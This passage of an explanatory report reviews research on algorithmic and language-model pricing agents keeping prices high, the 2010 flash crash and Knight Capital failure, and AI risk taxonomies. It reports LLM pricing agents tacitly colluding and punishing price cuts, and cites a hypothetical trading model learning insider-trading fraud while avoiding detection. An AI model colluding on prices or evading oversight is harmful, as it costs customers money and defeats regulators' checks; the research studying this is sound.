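High profits alone don't show that anything is deterring price cuts, so the researchers removed the conditions a threat needs to work. Programs with no memory of past prices, which can't respond to a cut, earned only slightly more than competing firms would. When the researchers lowered δ to 0.35, just below the threshold for a grim trigger, the gain fell to 16%. As much as 12% could have come from rounding the competitive price up to the nearest price on the list.

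In the most telling test, the researchers waited for prices to settle, then forced one of the two programs to cut its price for a single period, to the level that would earn it the most in that period. Both programs then ran normally. The other program usually cut its own price in the next period, and prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods. In one common case, both programs had settled at 1.78, and the other program responded to the cut by dropping its price to about 1.54. The forced cut lost the first program money overall in more than 95% of cases.

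The programs learned to punish a price cut temporarily and then return to high prices. This is milder than a grim trigger, which punishes a cut forever. Because both programs kept trying random prices, a grim trigger would soon have started a permanent price war by accident.

The result held under most changes to the market. The profit gain was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four, and it stayed above 70% when one seller had much lower costs. It fell below 60% when a rival entered and left at random, and undercutting was often profitable in that case.

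The main weakness is that the programs learn slowly. At a typical setting, prices took about 850,000 periods to settle, or eight years at one price every five minutes. A firm might try to train its program in a simulation first, but the coordination doesn't transfer well. When the researchers paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. The gain recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time, but to a somewhat lower level than before.

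### Collusion by mistake

Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024), in *Collusion by mistake*, argue that similar results can come from programs that stop exploring too soon. They analysed two Q-learning programs that have no memory and therefore can't punish each other. If exploration fades too quickly, such programs may never learn to compete.

Profits from the simulated market show how pricing programs could keep prices high without an agreement. In this example, each seller can charge only 1.473 or 1.925. Each earns 0.3375 if both charge the high price. If one cuts its price alone, it earns 0.3679 and its rival earns 0.1180. Without any threat of retaliation, the low price is always better. But suppose both programs charge the high price, and one estimates that the low price would earn only 0.25 per period, because its rival was often charging the low price too when it last tried it. With a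 learning rate of 0.15, the program would have to cut its price alone nine times to raise that estimate above 0.3375. If random experiments have nearly stopped, those nine cuts may never happen, and customers would keep paying the high price because the program's estimate of the low price stays too low.

Abada and colleagues found the same tendency in simulations of programs that did have a memory. Q-learners cooperated less the more they kept experimenting. When the researchers switched to more advanced learning methods, the apparent collusion disappeared, and the most advanced method consistently earned more than Q-learning when the two competed. A firm acting alone would therefore have no reason to choose Q-learning. Abada and colleagues suggest that choosing it anyway might be a sign of tacit collusion among the managers.

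Other research has also found high prices without punishment. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, studied programs that run price experiments and ignore competitors. When the experiments were informative enough, prices could rise as high as the monopoly level. *Less than meets the eye* (2024) extends the criticism to the forced-cut test. It argues that simultaneous experiments and slow learning produce both the high prices and the apparent punishments, and that neither causes the other.

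Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, replied that the method of exploration matters. Some of the programs that had reached high prices by mistake started with unrealistically high profit estimates for every price and tried another price whenever one earned less than estimated. Calvano and colleagues compared this method with random exploration in a market where the unit cost was 1 and the monopoly price was 2. Without memory, the programs that explored randomly settled at about 1.07, the lowest profitable price available, while those with inflated estimates stayed well above it. When the random explorers had memory and gave enough weight to future profit, they earned more than 80% of monopoly profit and punished price cuts.

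In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) provide independent support for this. They copied running markets, forced a price cut in each copy, and compared the copy with the original. This improves on the earlier test because even a seller that isn't trying to punish a rival lowers its price somewhat when the rival does. In this market, a seller that only maximises its current profit lowers its price by 29% to 44% of the rival's cut. The Q-learners lowered theirs by 130% of the cut, and the forced cut lost money.

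den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, are not convinced that the forced-cut test can identify collusion. They allowed only two prices, which leaves each seller 16 possible strategies, and checked every pair. Just two of the stable pairs keep prices high by punishing cuts. One is the grim trigger. The other is called win-stay, lose-shift, and under it a seller charges the high price if both sellers charged the same price last time and the low price otherwise. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) found that the most successful Q-learners in its own experiments used this strategy too. In den Boer and colleagues' simulations, about 43% of runs ended in one of the two punishing pairs, yet both sellers charged the high price about 75% of the time. Many of the high prices therefore had no stable threat behind them.

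They also constructed a pair of strategies that passes the forced-cut test without being an equilibrium. When the first seller cuts its price, both charge the low price for one period and then return to the high one, which looks like punishment. But the first seller never responds to cuts by the second, so the second could undercut it at any time. A price chart can therefore mislead readers about the sellers' strategies. If such lopsided pairs were common, though, forced cuts should often have been profitable, and Calvano and colleagues found that they almost never were.

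Their objection about time is harder to answer. With δ at 0.95, the first 165 periods carry at least 99.9% of the weight in a seller's discounted profits, and the programs choose prices at random in nearly all of those periods. No real business discounts its profits by 5% every few minutes, so a realistic δ would be much closer to 1. But as δ approached 1 in den Boer and colleagues' two-price market, the share of runs that ended in a punishing pair fell to zero.

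Q-learners can learn to punish price cuts, but few businesses could wait that long. Other learning methods mostly don't lead to high prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) matched seven standard methods against each other in a market where the cheaper seller wins every customer. Nearly all the pairings without a method called UCB ended at competitive prices. When two UCB programs competed, prices stayed near the highest allowed.

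### Evidence from real prices

The German petrol data come from a real market, where nobody could copy the stations and force one to undercut the others. Assad and colleagues had to infer from prices which stations had adopted pricing algorithms, so they must have mislabelled some. These errors would probably shrink the measured difference between adopters and other stations, making the estimated 38% rise in two-station areas too low.

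The pattern across areas is more informative than the average increase in margins. Stations that adopted pricing software alone did not gain, which fits an effect on competition much better than innocent explanations, such as the software predicting when drivers are in a hurry or saving staff from mistakes. Those benefits should have raised margins for stations that adopted alone as well.

The rise in margins doesn't prove that the programs had learned to threaten each other. Calvano and colleagues, who would benefit from that reading, say in their 2023 reply that field studies like this one usually can't identify the mechanism behind high prices. Margins took about a year to rise, which is consistent with slow learning but also gave a software company's staff enough time to notice that rivals match every cut and to adjust the settings by hand. The economists also couldn't see whether two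 neighbouring stations had bought their software from the same company. If the stations had, the case might be more like that of the landlords than like two programs learning separately.

Online shops provide some further evidence. More than a third of the sellers behind some 1,600 best-selling Amazon products had automated their pricing by 2015, according to research that Calvano and colleagues cite. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee 2026) lists two later studies. Musolff found repricing patterns on Amazon that are consistent with tacit collusion. Brown and MacKay showed that prices can rise for every seller when only some have faster pricing technology. This effect doesn't require algorithms that learn, because a slow seller who expects a fast rival to respond to any discount within minutes has little reason to offer one.

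### Language models as price setters

A firm that uses a large language model to set prices can skip the years of training, because the model has already learned from a great deal of text about markets and can start from a paragraph of instructions. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer were the first to test whether such models would also keep prices high.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers put two copies of GPT-4 in the market from Calvano's study for 300 periods. Each copy received the recent history of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself in the previous period. The researchers told each copy to maximise long-run profit and said nothing about cooperating with the rival. They compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One stressed avoiding anything that would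 undermine profitability. The other encouraged exploration and mentioned that pricing below the competitor can increase sales.

Both versions produced prices above the competitive level. Prices under the first were much higher, sometimes exceeding even the monopoly price, which reduces the sellers' own profits. An owner could easily choose either wording without thinking of collusion.

Fish and colleagues looked in two ways for evidence that copies of GPT-4 punish a rival's price cuts. First, they examined the notes GPT-4 wrote during the runs, in which it often wrote of wanting to avoid price wars. When they rewound a run and inserted such notes, later prices rose, so the notes affect behaviour. Second, they found that each copy's price tended to follow its rival's previous price up and down.

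Garra repeated the experiment with another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and found the same difference between the two instructions but lower prices. Under the first instruction, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price and only about 5% above the monopoly price. Under the second, the average price was below the competitive level.

Pricing agents can coordinate more easily when they are copies of one model, because they reason in much the same way. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied sellers that differed from one another. The agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, and the "patient" ones had instructions to maximise profit over a long period.

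| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on past prices than the other | 7% |
| One language model, one Q-learner | 2% to 8% |
| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in patience, data or type of algorithm reduced the price increase by more than half, but a difference in model size hardly reduced it. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed it.

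Lee's experiment gives less reason to rely on a variety of models to keep prices down. He put four sellers in each market and tested eleven combinations of cheap models from four companies. Four copies of Claude captured 79% of the extra profit available to a monopolist, four copies of Gemini 72%, and four copies of DeepSeek's model 24%. Four copies of GPT captured none of it, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and never settled. On average, markets with a mix of models were no more competitive than those with copies of a single model. Adding Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, tended to raise the share of extra profit captured, while adding Claude tended to lower it.

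The number of sellers alone doesn't explain these results either. With four sellers, Keppo and colleagues found only modest price rises, while Lee found large ones. The choice of model seems to matter at least as much as the number of sellers or whether they all use the same model.

The way a firm connects a model to its prices can matter just as much. Bichler and colleagues found that language models kept prices high against each other when each chose a new price every period after seeing the full history, including its rival's prices. A cheaper arrangement consults the model only every 25 periods or so, shows it a summary of its own profits and lets software draw prices from the range it suggests. Two models working that way drifted towards competitive prices. When the researchers paired one arrangement with the other, one model sometimes held a high price for a while and then undercut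 its rival to win customers, a pattern that can be mistaken for a price war on a chart.

Keppo and colleagues say their experiments don't show how the models keep prices up, and they argue, correctly, that customers lose the same amount whatever the mechanism. But as Tran and Yu point out, prices kept high by a threat call for a different remedy from prices that are high because sellers have misread their market.

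Pricing agents show little sign of threatening to punish price cuts. In Lee's mixed markets, a Gemini seller that a rival had just undercut lowered its own price only about one time in five. Tran and Yu forced price cuts on nine kinds of language-model agent that had instructions but no special training, and only GPT-5.2 punished the cut. It fully matched a 10% cut but reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Many of the other models seemed to pick prices by habit. Restating all money amounts in a currency unit a tenth as large moved six of the seven price levels Tran and Yu checked, even though it changed nothing in the market itself.

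Tran and Yu's findings also weaken the earlier evidence of punishment. Some open models wrote about price wars in up to 16% of their answers but never started one. A model told to consider only the current period has no reason to punish, yet its prices also followed its rival's previous price. Fish and colleagues' experiment with inserted notes is still good evidence that worry about price wars can raise GPT-4's prices, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 would have retaliated.

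Training can change how a model sets prices. Tran and Yu used reinforcement learning to train a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against three kinds of opponent. Trained against itself, it learned to ignore its rival and add a fixed amount to its costs, which put its prices near the competitive level. Trained against a seller that always copied its last price, it learned to set a high price and keep it there. It had not encountered a price cut in training, so when the researchers paired it with a copy of itself, neither copy responded to price cuts.

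When trained against an opponent that often undercut it, the model instead learned to match the cuts, because matching won back customers straight away. Two copies of this model also charged about twice their cost, but now a seller that cut its price by 10% could lose money. This happened in four of nine training runs. The deterrent was weak, since cuts of up to 5% were still profitable, and nobody had set out to create it. In normal trading, the pair that punished cuts and the pair that ignored them charged nearly the same prices and earned nearly the same profits, so a regulator looking only at those trading records could not have told them apart.

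## How trading algorithms that each follow their rules can crash a market

The pricing programs in the simulations kept prices high after thousands of rounds of training. The selling program at the centre of the 2010 flash crash followed one fixed rule for about twenty minutes. According to the regulators, the damage came from how that rule interacted with other firms' programs.

### How the market worked

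A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something later at a price fixed today. The fund was selling E-mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index and settle in cash. For each point the index rises, the buyer of a contract gains $50 and the seller loses $50. A fund that owns shares can sell E-minis as a hedge, because it gains on the contracts when its shares fall.

E-minis trade only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's (CME) electronic system. Its order book lists unaccepted offers to buy and sell, sorted by price in quarter-point steps called ticks. A seller in a hurry accepts the highest offer to buy, then the next highest, and so on. Traders can see the total size of the offers at each of the ten best prices on each side but usually can't pick out individual orders, according to the CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable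 Relief* (2015), filed against Sarao.

A market is liquid if people can trade large amounts without moving the price much. In the week of the crash, about 500 contracts were typically on offer at the best price. Suppose buyers want 500 contracts at 1,100 points and 500 more at each tick below. Selling 1,800 contracts at once would push the price down three ticks, or 0.07%. If buyers wanted only 50 at each tick, the same sale would push it down 35 ticks, or 0.8%.

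Market makers supply much of this liquidity. They offer to buy and sell throughout the day, earn the small gap between the two prices, and try not to hold much of what they trade. High-frequency traders do something similar with fast programs that trade far more often. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 such accounts among more than 15,000 that traded the E-mini that week, and those 16 made up about a third of all trading in the three days before the crash. None of these traders was required to keep buying when prices fell.

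### The afternoon of 6 May

Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt. Between early morning and 2:30 p.m. New York time, the value of waiting offers to buy E-minis had dropped from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion, according to the regulators' staff report, whose summary appears in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). The report gives this sequence for the E-mini:

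| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's algorithm starts selling. High-frequency traders, longer-term investors and arbitrageurs buy. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who have built up about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000 of them. The price falls about 3%. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts, many with each other, and end up with only about 200 more than before. The price falls another 1.7%. |
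| 2:45:28 | Offers to buy have shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts. The exchange's software stops trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price steadies and soon begins to rise. |
| 2:51 | The fund's algorithm finishes. |
| 3:08 | The price is nearly back to where it was before the drop. |

The arbitrageurs spread the fall to the stock market. They profit from price differences between the futures and the shares in the index, so as they bought cheap E-minis, they sold shares, or funds that hold the whole index.

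Many firms that normally bought and sold shares had programmed their systems to pause after a sudden price move. At about 2:45 these systems began to pause, and staff had to decide whether to keep trading. They worried that the prices were errors, that the exchanges would later cancel some trades and leave them exposed, or that there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about. Many firms withdrew from the market completely. Pausing is a sensible precaution for one firm, but when many firms paused together, some shares had no real buyers left.

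Orders to sell those shares at any price then met "stub quotes", placeholder offers that market makers post at absurd prices to fulfil their duty to quote at all times. Accenture, a consulting company, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 by 2:50, according to an account quoted in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016). Such prices were rare. More than 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold within 10% of their 2:40 price.

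### A rule that fed on its own effects

The fund's algorithm was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, so it would sell 1,800 contracts after a minute in which the market traded 20,000. If high-frequency traders then passed contracts back and forth until a minute's volume reached 100,000, the algorithm would sell 9,000, even if no new investors wanted to hold them.

Whether this loop runs out of control depends on how much trading each sale sets off. Let *k* be the number of contracts traded for every contract the fund sells, including the sale itself, and suppose that unrelated trading comes to 18,200 contracts a minute. Then:

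volume this minute = 18,200 + *k* × the fund's sales this minute

the fund's sales next minute = 0.09 × volume this minute

If nobody resells anything, *k* is 1, volume stays at 20,000 and the fund sells 1,800 contracts every minute. With more reselling, its sales grow:

| Contracts traded per contract sold (*k*) | Sales in minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 | Level eventually reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
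| 1 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| 5 | 1,800 | 2,448 | 2,740 | 2,978 |
| 9 | 1,800 | 3,096 | 4,146 | 8,621 |
| 12 | 1,800 | 3,582 | 5,507 | None |

The threshold is 1/0.09, or about 11. Above it, sales keep growing until the fund has nothing left to sell. A minimum price would end the loop, because the algorithm would stop selling once the market fell below that price.

The fund had handled another sale, at least as large, more carefully within the previous year. It used human traders and several algorithms, which together took account of price and time as well as volume, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. If Flood's sources had this sale in mind when they defended the algorithm, it had been used alongside traders and other algorithms, and over a much longer period.

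The speed of selling doesn't explain the crash by itself. By 2:45 the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts, about 2,700 a minute. It must have sold the other 40,000 in about six minutes, more than twice as fast, yet the price rose during those minutes because buyers had come back.

### What high-frequency traders did

In the thirteen minutes before the pause, investors reducing their holdings sold more than 80,000 contracts, while investors buying to keep bought only about 50,000, which left about 30,000 for other traders to take. The high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any day that week, and the ordinary market makers never held more than 1,500. Both groups could briefly hold a little of the surplus, but they had never been willing to hold most of it. Arbitrageurs and other short-term traders took the larger part.

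Kirilenko and colleagues used the exchange's confidential records to compare changes in high-frequency traders' holdings with changes in price, second by second. On the three days before the crash, these traders had tended to buy as the price rose and sell as it fell, then partly reverse those trades within about ten seconds. This relationship hardly changed while the price collapsed on 6 May, whereas the relationship for ordinary market makers did change.

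However, the usual behaviour of high-frequency traders did some harm. They were good at taking the last offers at a price just before it moved. When the price was about to drop a tick, they did about 55% of the selling that used up the remaining buy offers, compared with 34% of all selling to existing buy offers. Once the price had dropped, their share fell to 15%. Slower traders who might have sold at the old price had to accept the lower one.

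The paper's conclusions became more cautious over the years. The 2011 version said that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but that their responses made it worse. The 2014 version said these traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". The final version reports that their trading pattern did not change and explicitly avoids drawing causal conclusions from that comparison.

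These statements are compatible. A program that sells 2,000 contracts whenever it holds too many does little damage if buyers want 500 at every tick, and a lot if they want 50. The records support the view that high-frequency traders amplified the fall, especially in its last fifteen seconds, but they can't show how far the price would have fallen without those traders. They also cover only completed trades, so they don't show which of their buy orders the traders had cancelled.

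### Who or what else was to blame

Waddell & Reed denied that its order had disrupted the market. In a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, it said it was one of about 250 firms trading E-minis during the fall and that the market normally absorbs orders of that size easily. The exchange agreed, pointing out in its response to the regulators, reproduced by Misunderstood Finance (2010), that the order made up only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while it was being carried out.

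Trading volume is a poor measure of the order's importance, just as it was a poor guide for the algorithm, because reselling inflates it. Investors sold 30,000 more contracts than other investors bought, and the fund alone sold 35,000. Without the fund's sales, investors would have bought slightly more than they sold. This calculation exaggerates the order's importance, since some of the buyers came in only because the price had fallen, but it shows that the order was big enough to matter.

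The data firm Nanex argued that the fund never accepted other people's offers to buy. If it had only posted offers to sell and waited for buyers, it would have done much less to push the price down. But Kirilenko and colleagues report that Menkveld and Yueshen, two economists who obtained the fund's own trading data, found that half of its orders were market orders, which execute immediately at the best price available.

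Sarao's fake orders are a weaker explanation. His program placed four to six very large sell orders at least three or four ticks above the lowest asking price, where they were visible but unlikely to trade, and moved them whenever the market moved. The CFTC (2015) said the program ran continuously for more than two hours before the steep drop and applied close to $200 million of selling pressure. Other traders' programs track the balance of buy and sell orders, so they may have sold or held back because of supply that didn't exist.

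This effect seems to have normally been small. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016), whose findings Sarao accepted when he settled, the program usually ran for about seven minutes at a time, and the price dropped by a little over one tick on average while it ran. In the crash, the price dropped by more than 200 ticks.

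Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin reached a similar conclusion by examining the order book at one-millisecond intervals. Across 34 sampled trading days, they estimated that the price fell by at most 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of one per cent) in the five seconds after 2,400 extra contracts appeared on the sell side at Sarao's preferred distance from the market price. In the crash, the price fell by about 500 basis points. They also found that the order book had been similarly lopsided on several days in late April and early May, when no crash followed.

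Their estimate describes average behaviour, mostly on ordinary days, and a nervous market may react more strongly. They concede that nobody can now disprove that some programs were searching for imbalances deep in the order book and left the market because of them. But they think it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash. Even the US criminal complaint (BrokeAndBroker, *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case*) said only that he contributed to an imbalance that was one cause among several. He had also cancelled his orders about a minute before the steepest part of the fall, although buyers scared off earlier might not have returned at once.

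Late data may have contributed too. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that reports of trades in SPY, a large fund that tracks the same index, began arriving with growing delays at about the time the crash started. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the system labelled those reports as late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. Traders who couldn't trust the prices on their screens had good reason to stop trading. But heavy trading could also have caused the delays, and Aldrich and colleagues call their observations preliminary. The regulators did not believe the delays were the main cause.

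The five-second pause came just before the late reports were labeled, so it is hard to separate their possible effects on the recovery. The CME Group (2010) credited the pause with giving buyers time to return, and the regulators largely agreed. The pause didn't restore the link between markets, however. SPY's order book on Nasdaq normally responded to price changes in Chicago within about eight milliseconds, but Aldrich and colleagues could find no response for nearly ten minutes after the pause. They suspect that arbitrageurs had reached the limits on how much they were allowed to hold.

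The regulators' explanation remains the best supported. An unusually large sell order, executed without regard to price, reached a market short of buyers, and other programs sped up the fall. Aldrich and colleagues found this explanation consistent with the order book and built a simulation in which the same conditions produced a crash without any news. However, the simulation shows only that the mechanism is possible, and nobody can rerun the afternoon without the fund's order to see whether the market would still have crashed.

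### Knight Capital's faulty update

On 1 August 2012, the brokerage firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the loss to an update of the software that sent customers' orders to the exchanges. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth, which still held a trading function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software used the same signal that had once switched that function on.

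The old function split a customer's order into many small ones and was supposed to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that triggered the stop, and it had not tested the function since. When the market opened, the eighth server received 212 customer orders and kept sending small orders for each one without stopping. It made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes.

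Knight's system had sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning the error before trading began, but the firm hadn't designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading while the price moved by more than 10%, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have and some got better ones.

This was a mistake in the sense used for the power grid and the sandpaper advice. The server lacked the information that the orders were already complete, although another part of Knight's system had it. Nobody at Knight wanted the trades. Most of the loss would probably have been prevented if a second technician had checked the update, or if a program had compared outgoing orders with incoming ones. Knight later paid a $12 million penalty, which the SEC (2013) tied to the firm's inadequate safeguards.

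The programs of 2010 are harder to classify. The fund's algorithm also lacked information, because it ignored price, but the fund had chosen it to work that way. The choice was careless in hindsight, but the algorithm sold what the fund wanted to sell, at the rate the fund had set. The high-frequency traders' programs and the stock traders' automatic pauses also did what their owners intended. Correcting a fault would have stopped Knight's trades, but the programs of 2010 had no comparable fault. A ban could have stopped Sarao's misuse, but that misuse probably explains little of the fall.

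### Later crashes

On 15 October 2014, the market for US government debt had an episode similar to the 2010 crash, which Kirilenko and colleagues remark had seemed for a time like an isolated event. The yield on ten-year Treasury bonds fell by 0.16 percentage points and rebounded within about twelve minutes, without any obvious news. A bond's price rises when its yield falls, so prices shot up, whereas in 2010 they had fallen. *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015), a report by five US agencies, identified no single cause. No single large order stood out as the fund's had in 2010.

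The feedback was easier to see in the cryptocurrency market in October 2025, because the rules that drove it were public. Many traders buy cryptocurrency with borrowed money. Suppose a trader puts up $10 and borrows $90 to buy $100 of bitcoin, and the exchange's software automatically sells the position once the trader's own share falls to $5. A 5% fall in the price triggers that sale. If many such sales push the total fall to 8%, they trigger the sale of positions whose owners put up $13 of the $100, and so on.

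Unlike the two earlier episodes, this one started with real news. On 10 October, President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and prices began to fall. The data firm CoinGlass counted about $19 billion of positions that exchanges forcibly closed within a day. Some exchanges also closed winning positions, because the losers' money no longer covered what they owed, so traders who had bet correctly lost their protection in the middle of the crash. The exchanges had built the automatic sales to protect themselves from unpaid debts, and those sales help to explain why prices fell so far.

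### AI traders that behave alike

None of these crashes needed advanced AI, but central banks worry that AI could make similar ones more likely if many firms rely on the same few models or train their own on the same data. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that such firms could take similar positions and then all sell in the same crisis. It also warned of a risk closer to misalignment, in which a trading model learns that market stress is profitable and takes actions that cause it. The committee presented this as a future risk and reported no cases of it.

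Experimental evidence is mixed on whether AI traders would follow each other. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Hansen and Lee, economists at US Federal Reserve institutions, used language models to repeat a trading experiment earlier run with human professionals. They report that the models relied more on their own information than the humans had and were less inclined to copy the crowd. However, models explicitly told to maximise profit could be led to follow others when doing so was profitable.

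Less copying wouldn't remove the danger, because programs can make the same trade without copying each other. In 2010, the same falling prices triggered the stock traders' automatic pauses, and would have done so even if no firm had known what the others were doing. Likewise, two copies of one language model might both sell after reading the same alarming headline. Using models from different companies could help, but Lee's pricing experiment is a reason not to count on it, since mixed markets were on average no more competitive than uniform ones.

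In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji found another way similar programs can go wrong together. They simulated traders that learn by trial and error, as the Q-learning sellers did. The programs earned more than competing traders should, without any agreement or communication. In some conditions, a threat of retaliation sustained the extra profit. In others, the programs had all learned to avoid aggressive trading because they gave up on it too early after bad luck. Their restraint made simulated prices less informative and the market less liquid. The fund's order also did its damage in a market short of liquidity.

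## How risk taxonomies sort the three cases

Researchers sort AI risks by asking who intended the harm, who could have prevented it, or what the software was optimizing for. Five influential schemes apply these questions in different ways, and they classify the feed, the petrol stations and the flash crash differently. Several of their tests depend on facts outsiders can rarely check, such as what a company knew in a particular year.

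### The last step before the harm

Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that misuse and accidents both concern the last step in the chain of causes, either a person using the technology unethically, most clearly out of malice, or a system behaving in ways nobody intended. To identify structural risks, they look further back and ask whether the level of risk would have stayed about the same if one agent had behaved differently. They compare such risks to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

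On Twitter, the last step was a ranker placing a hostile tweet near the top of a user's feed. Nobody did this out of malice, so it was not a clear case of misuse, though a critic could call it unethical to profit from anger. It was not clearly an accident either, because the ranker ordered tweets by predicted engagement, as its makers intended, and only the effect on readers was unwelcome.

The structural test then depends on who counts as one agent. Managers could have overruled a single engineer who objected to the weights, leaving the risk unchanged. The company as a whole could have changed its ranking and lowered the risk for its own users. Whether that would have lowered the risk for society is less clear, because some users might have moved to a rival that still ranked for engagement.

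At the petrol stations, the last step was a program setting a price and a driver paying it. Nobody has shown that the owners were malicious, and if they bought the software to raise margins, it did what they wanted. The result of the structural test depends on whether it is applied to a single area or to the whole country. In an area with two stations, one owner's refusal to buy the software would have protected local drivers, but not drivers elsewhere in Germany, whose prices depended on many other owners with the same reason to buy it.

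In the flash crash, one agent may have determined whether a crash happened that day without much affecting the underlying risk of one. If the regulators are right, a price limit on the fund's order would have prevented the crash that afternoon. But buyers were already scarce, and another large order could have started a similar crash on another volatile day. The 2014 Treasury market episode supports this reading because no single large order caused it. Someone looking only for a malicious last step would find Sarao, whose fake orders probably explain little of the fall.

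Zwetsloot and Dafoe offer the structural view as a complement to the other two, so a case can fit more than one. The view adds two questions to any case: how the technology changes people's incentives, and how existing incentives shape the technology. The second question is useful for feeds even though a company can change its own feed. Facebook redesigned its ranking in 2018 partly because engagement was falling, and an investigator who examined only the ranker's last decision would miss that pressure.

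### Harm the developer accepts

Shah and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, group risks by the kind of remedy they call for. Most of their tests refer to the developer:

| Area | Test |
|---|---|
| Misuse | A user intentionally uses the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. |
| Misalignment | The system's outputs cause harm for intrinsic reasons that its designers would not endorse. |
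| Mistake | A short sequence of outputs directly causes harm that the developer did not intend, and the system did not know that it would. |
| Structural risk | Harm comes from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems, and no single change would have prevented it. |

An intrinsic reason is a factor in the system or its training, even if the system couldn't put it into words. An extrinsic reason lies in the system's surroundings. For example, an AI that tells a joke about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral has made a mistake. Shah and colleagues also define a misaligned system more briefly as one that "knowingly" causes harm, but they use the word so broadly that an instinctive bias picked up in training counts as knowledge.

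Twitter's feed doesn't meet the misuse test. Readers did not ask the ranker to harm anyone, and the company could not use it against the developer's intent because the company was the developer. Misalignment is harder to rule out. The ranker promoted a hostile tweet because it predicted replies and other reactions, and both the predictions and the weights were inside the system, so the reason was intrinsic. The ranker was misaligned with its designers if they would not have endorsed promoting a tweet for that reason, but not if they would have accepted the hostility to get engagement.

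Under Shah and colleagues' definition, whether a system is misaligned can depend on its designers' attitude. They count a loan-assessment system as misaligned when it disproportionately rejects applicants from minority groups. If a bank built such a system and its designers approved of the bias, the system would no longer be misaligned by the letter of the definition, even though it made the same decisions. The bank wouldn't be misusing it either, since nobody would be acting against the developer's intent.

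In the petrol case, the developer is a software company and the operator is a petrol station. Both want higher margins, so a station owner who switches the software on is not misusing it. Using it to enforce a secret agreement with a rival, against the software company's terms, would be misuse.

Misalignment again depends on endorsement. In the simulations, a Q-learning program held its price because it had learned to estimate that a cut would be less profitable, which is an intrinsic reason. Shah and colleagues call a similar share-trading system misaligned. In training, it is rewarded for making money and penalised if caught insider trading, so it may learn to commit fraud and avoid detection. A pricing program trained on profit alone has no penalty to evade, and its designers may welcome the result. Nobody outside the petrol software companies knows whether their designers expected neighbouring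 stations to stop undercutting each other, or what they would have thought of it.

The programs in the flash crash also acted for reasons their designers had chosen. The fund's algorithm sold because other people were trading, and high-frequency programs sold because they held too many contracts. None of these programs was misaligned with its designers, and their operators weren't trying to cause harm. Even Sarao's spoofing would count as misuse only if it went against the intent of whoever wrote his program. It would clearly count under a definition of misuse that leaves out the developer.

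Harm that a developer accepts can therefore fall outside both misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues partly anticipate this. They say that their definition of misalignment covers only some of the concerns other writers include, and that they would class most failures to align many AI systems with many people as structural risks. They also call their four areas "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive", so a harm that fits none of them doesn't refute the scheme. But the scheme may then be no help to someone dealing with a feed whose maker knows what it does and keeps it running.

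In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call a system misaligned when it pursues outcomes that conflict with human values, "irrespective of developer intentions". This would cover a feed that spreads anger with its maker's approval, and perhaps pricing software too, although someone would still have to decide whose values count. However, their fuller account says that misalignment occurs despite good human intentions, which seems to exclude cases where the company knows about the harm. They treat corporate indifference separately, as an "amplifier" that makes every kind of risk more likely and more severe.

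### Is a feed different from a flattering chatbot?

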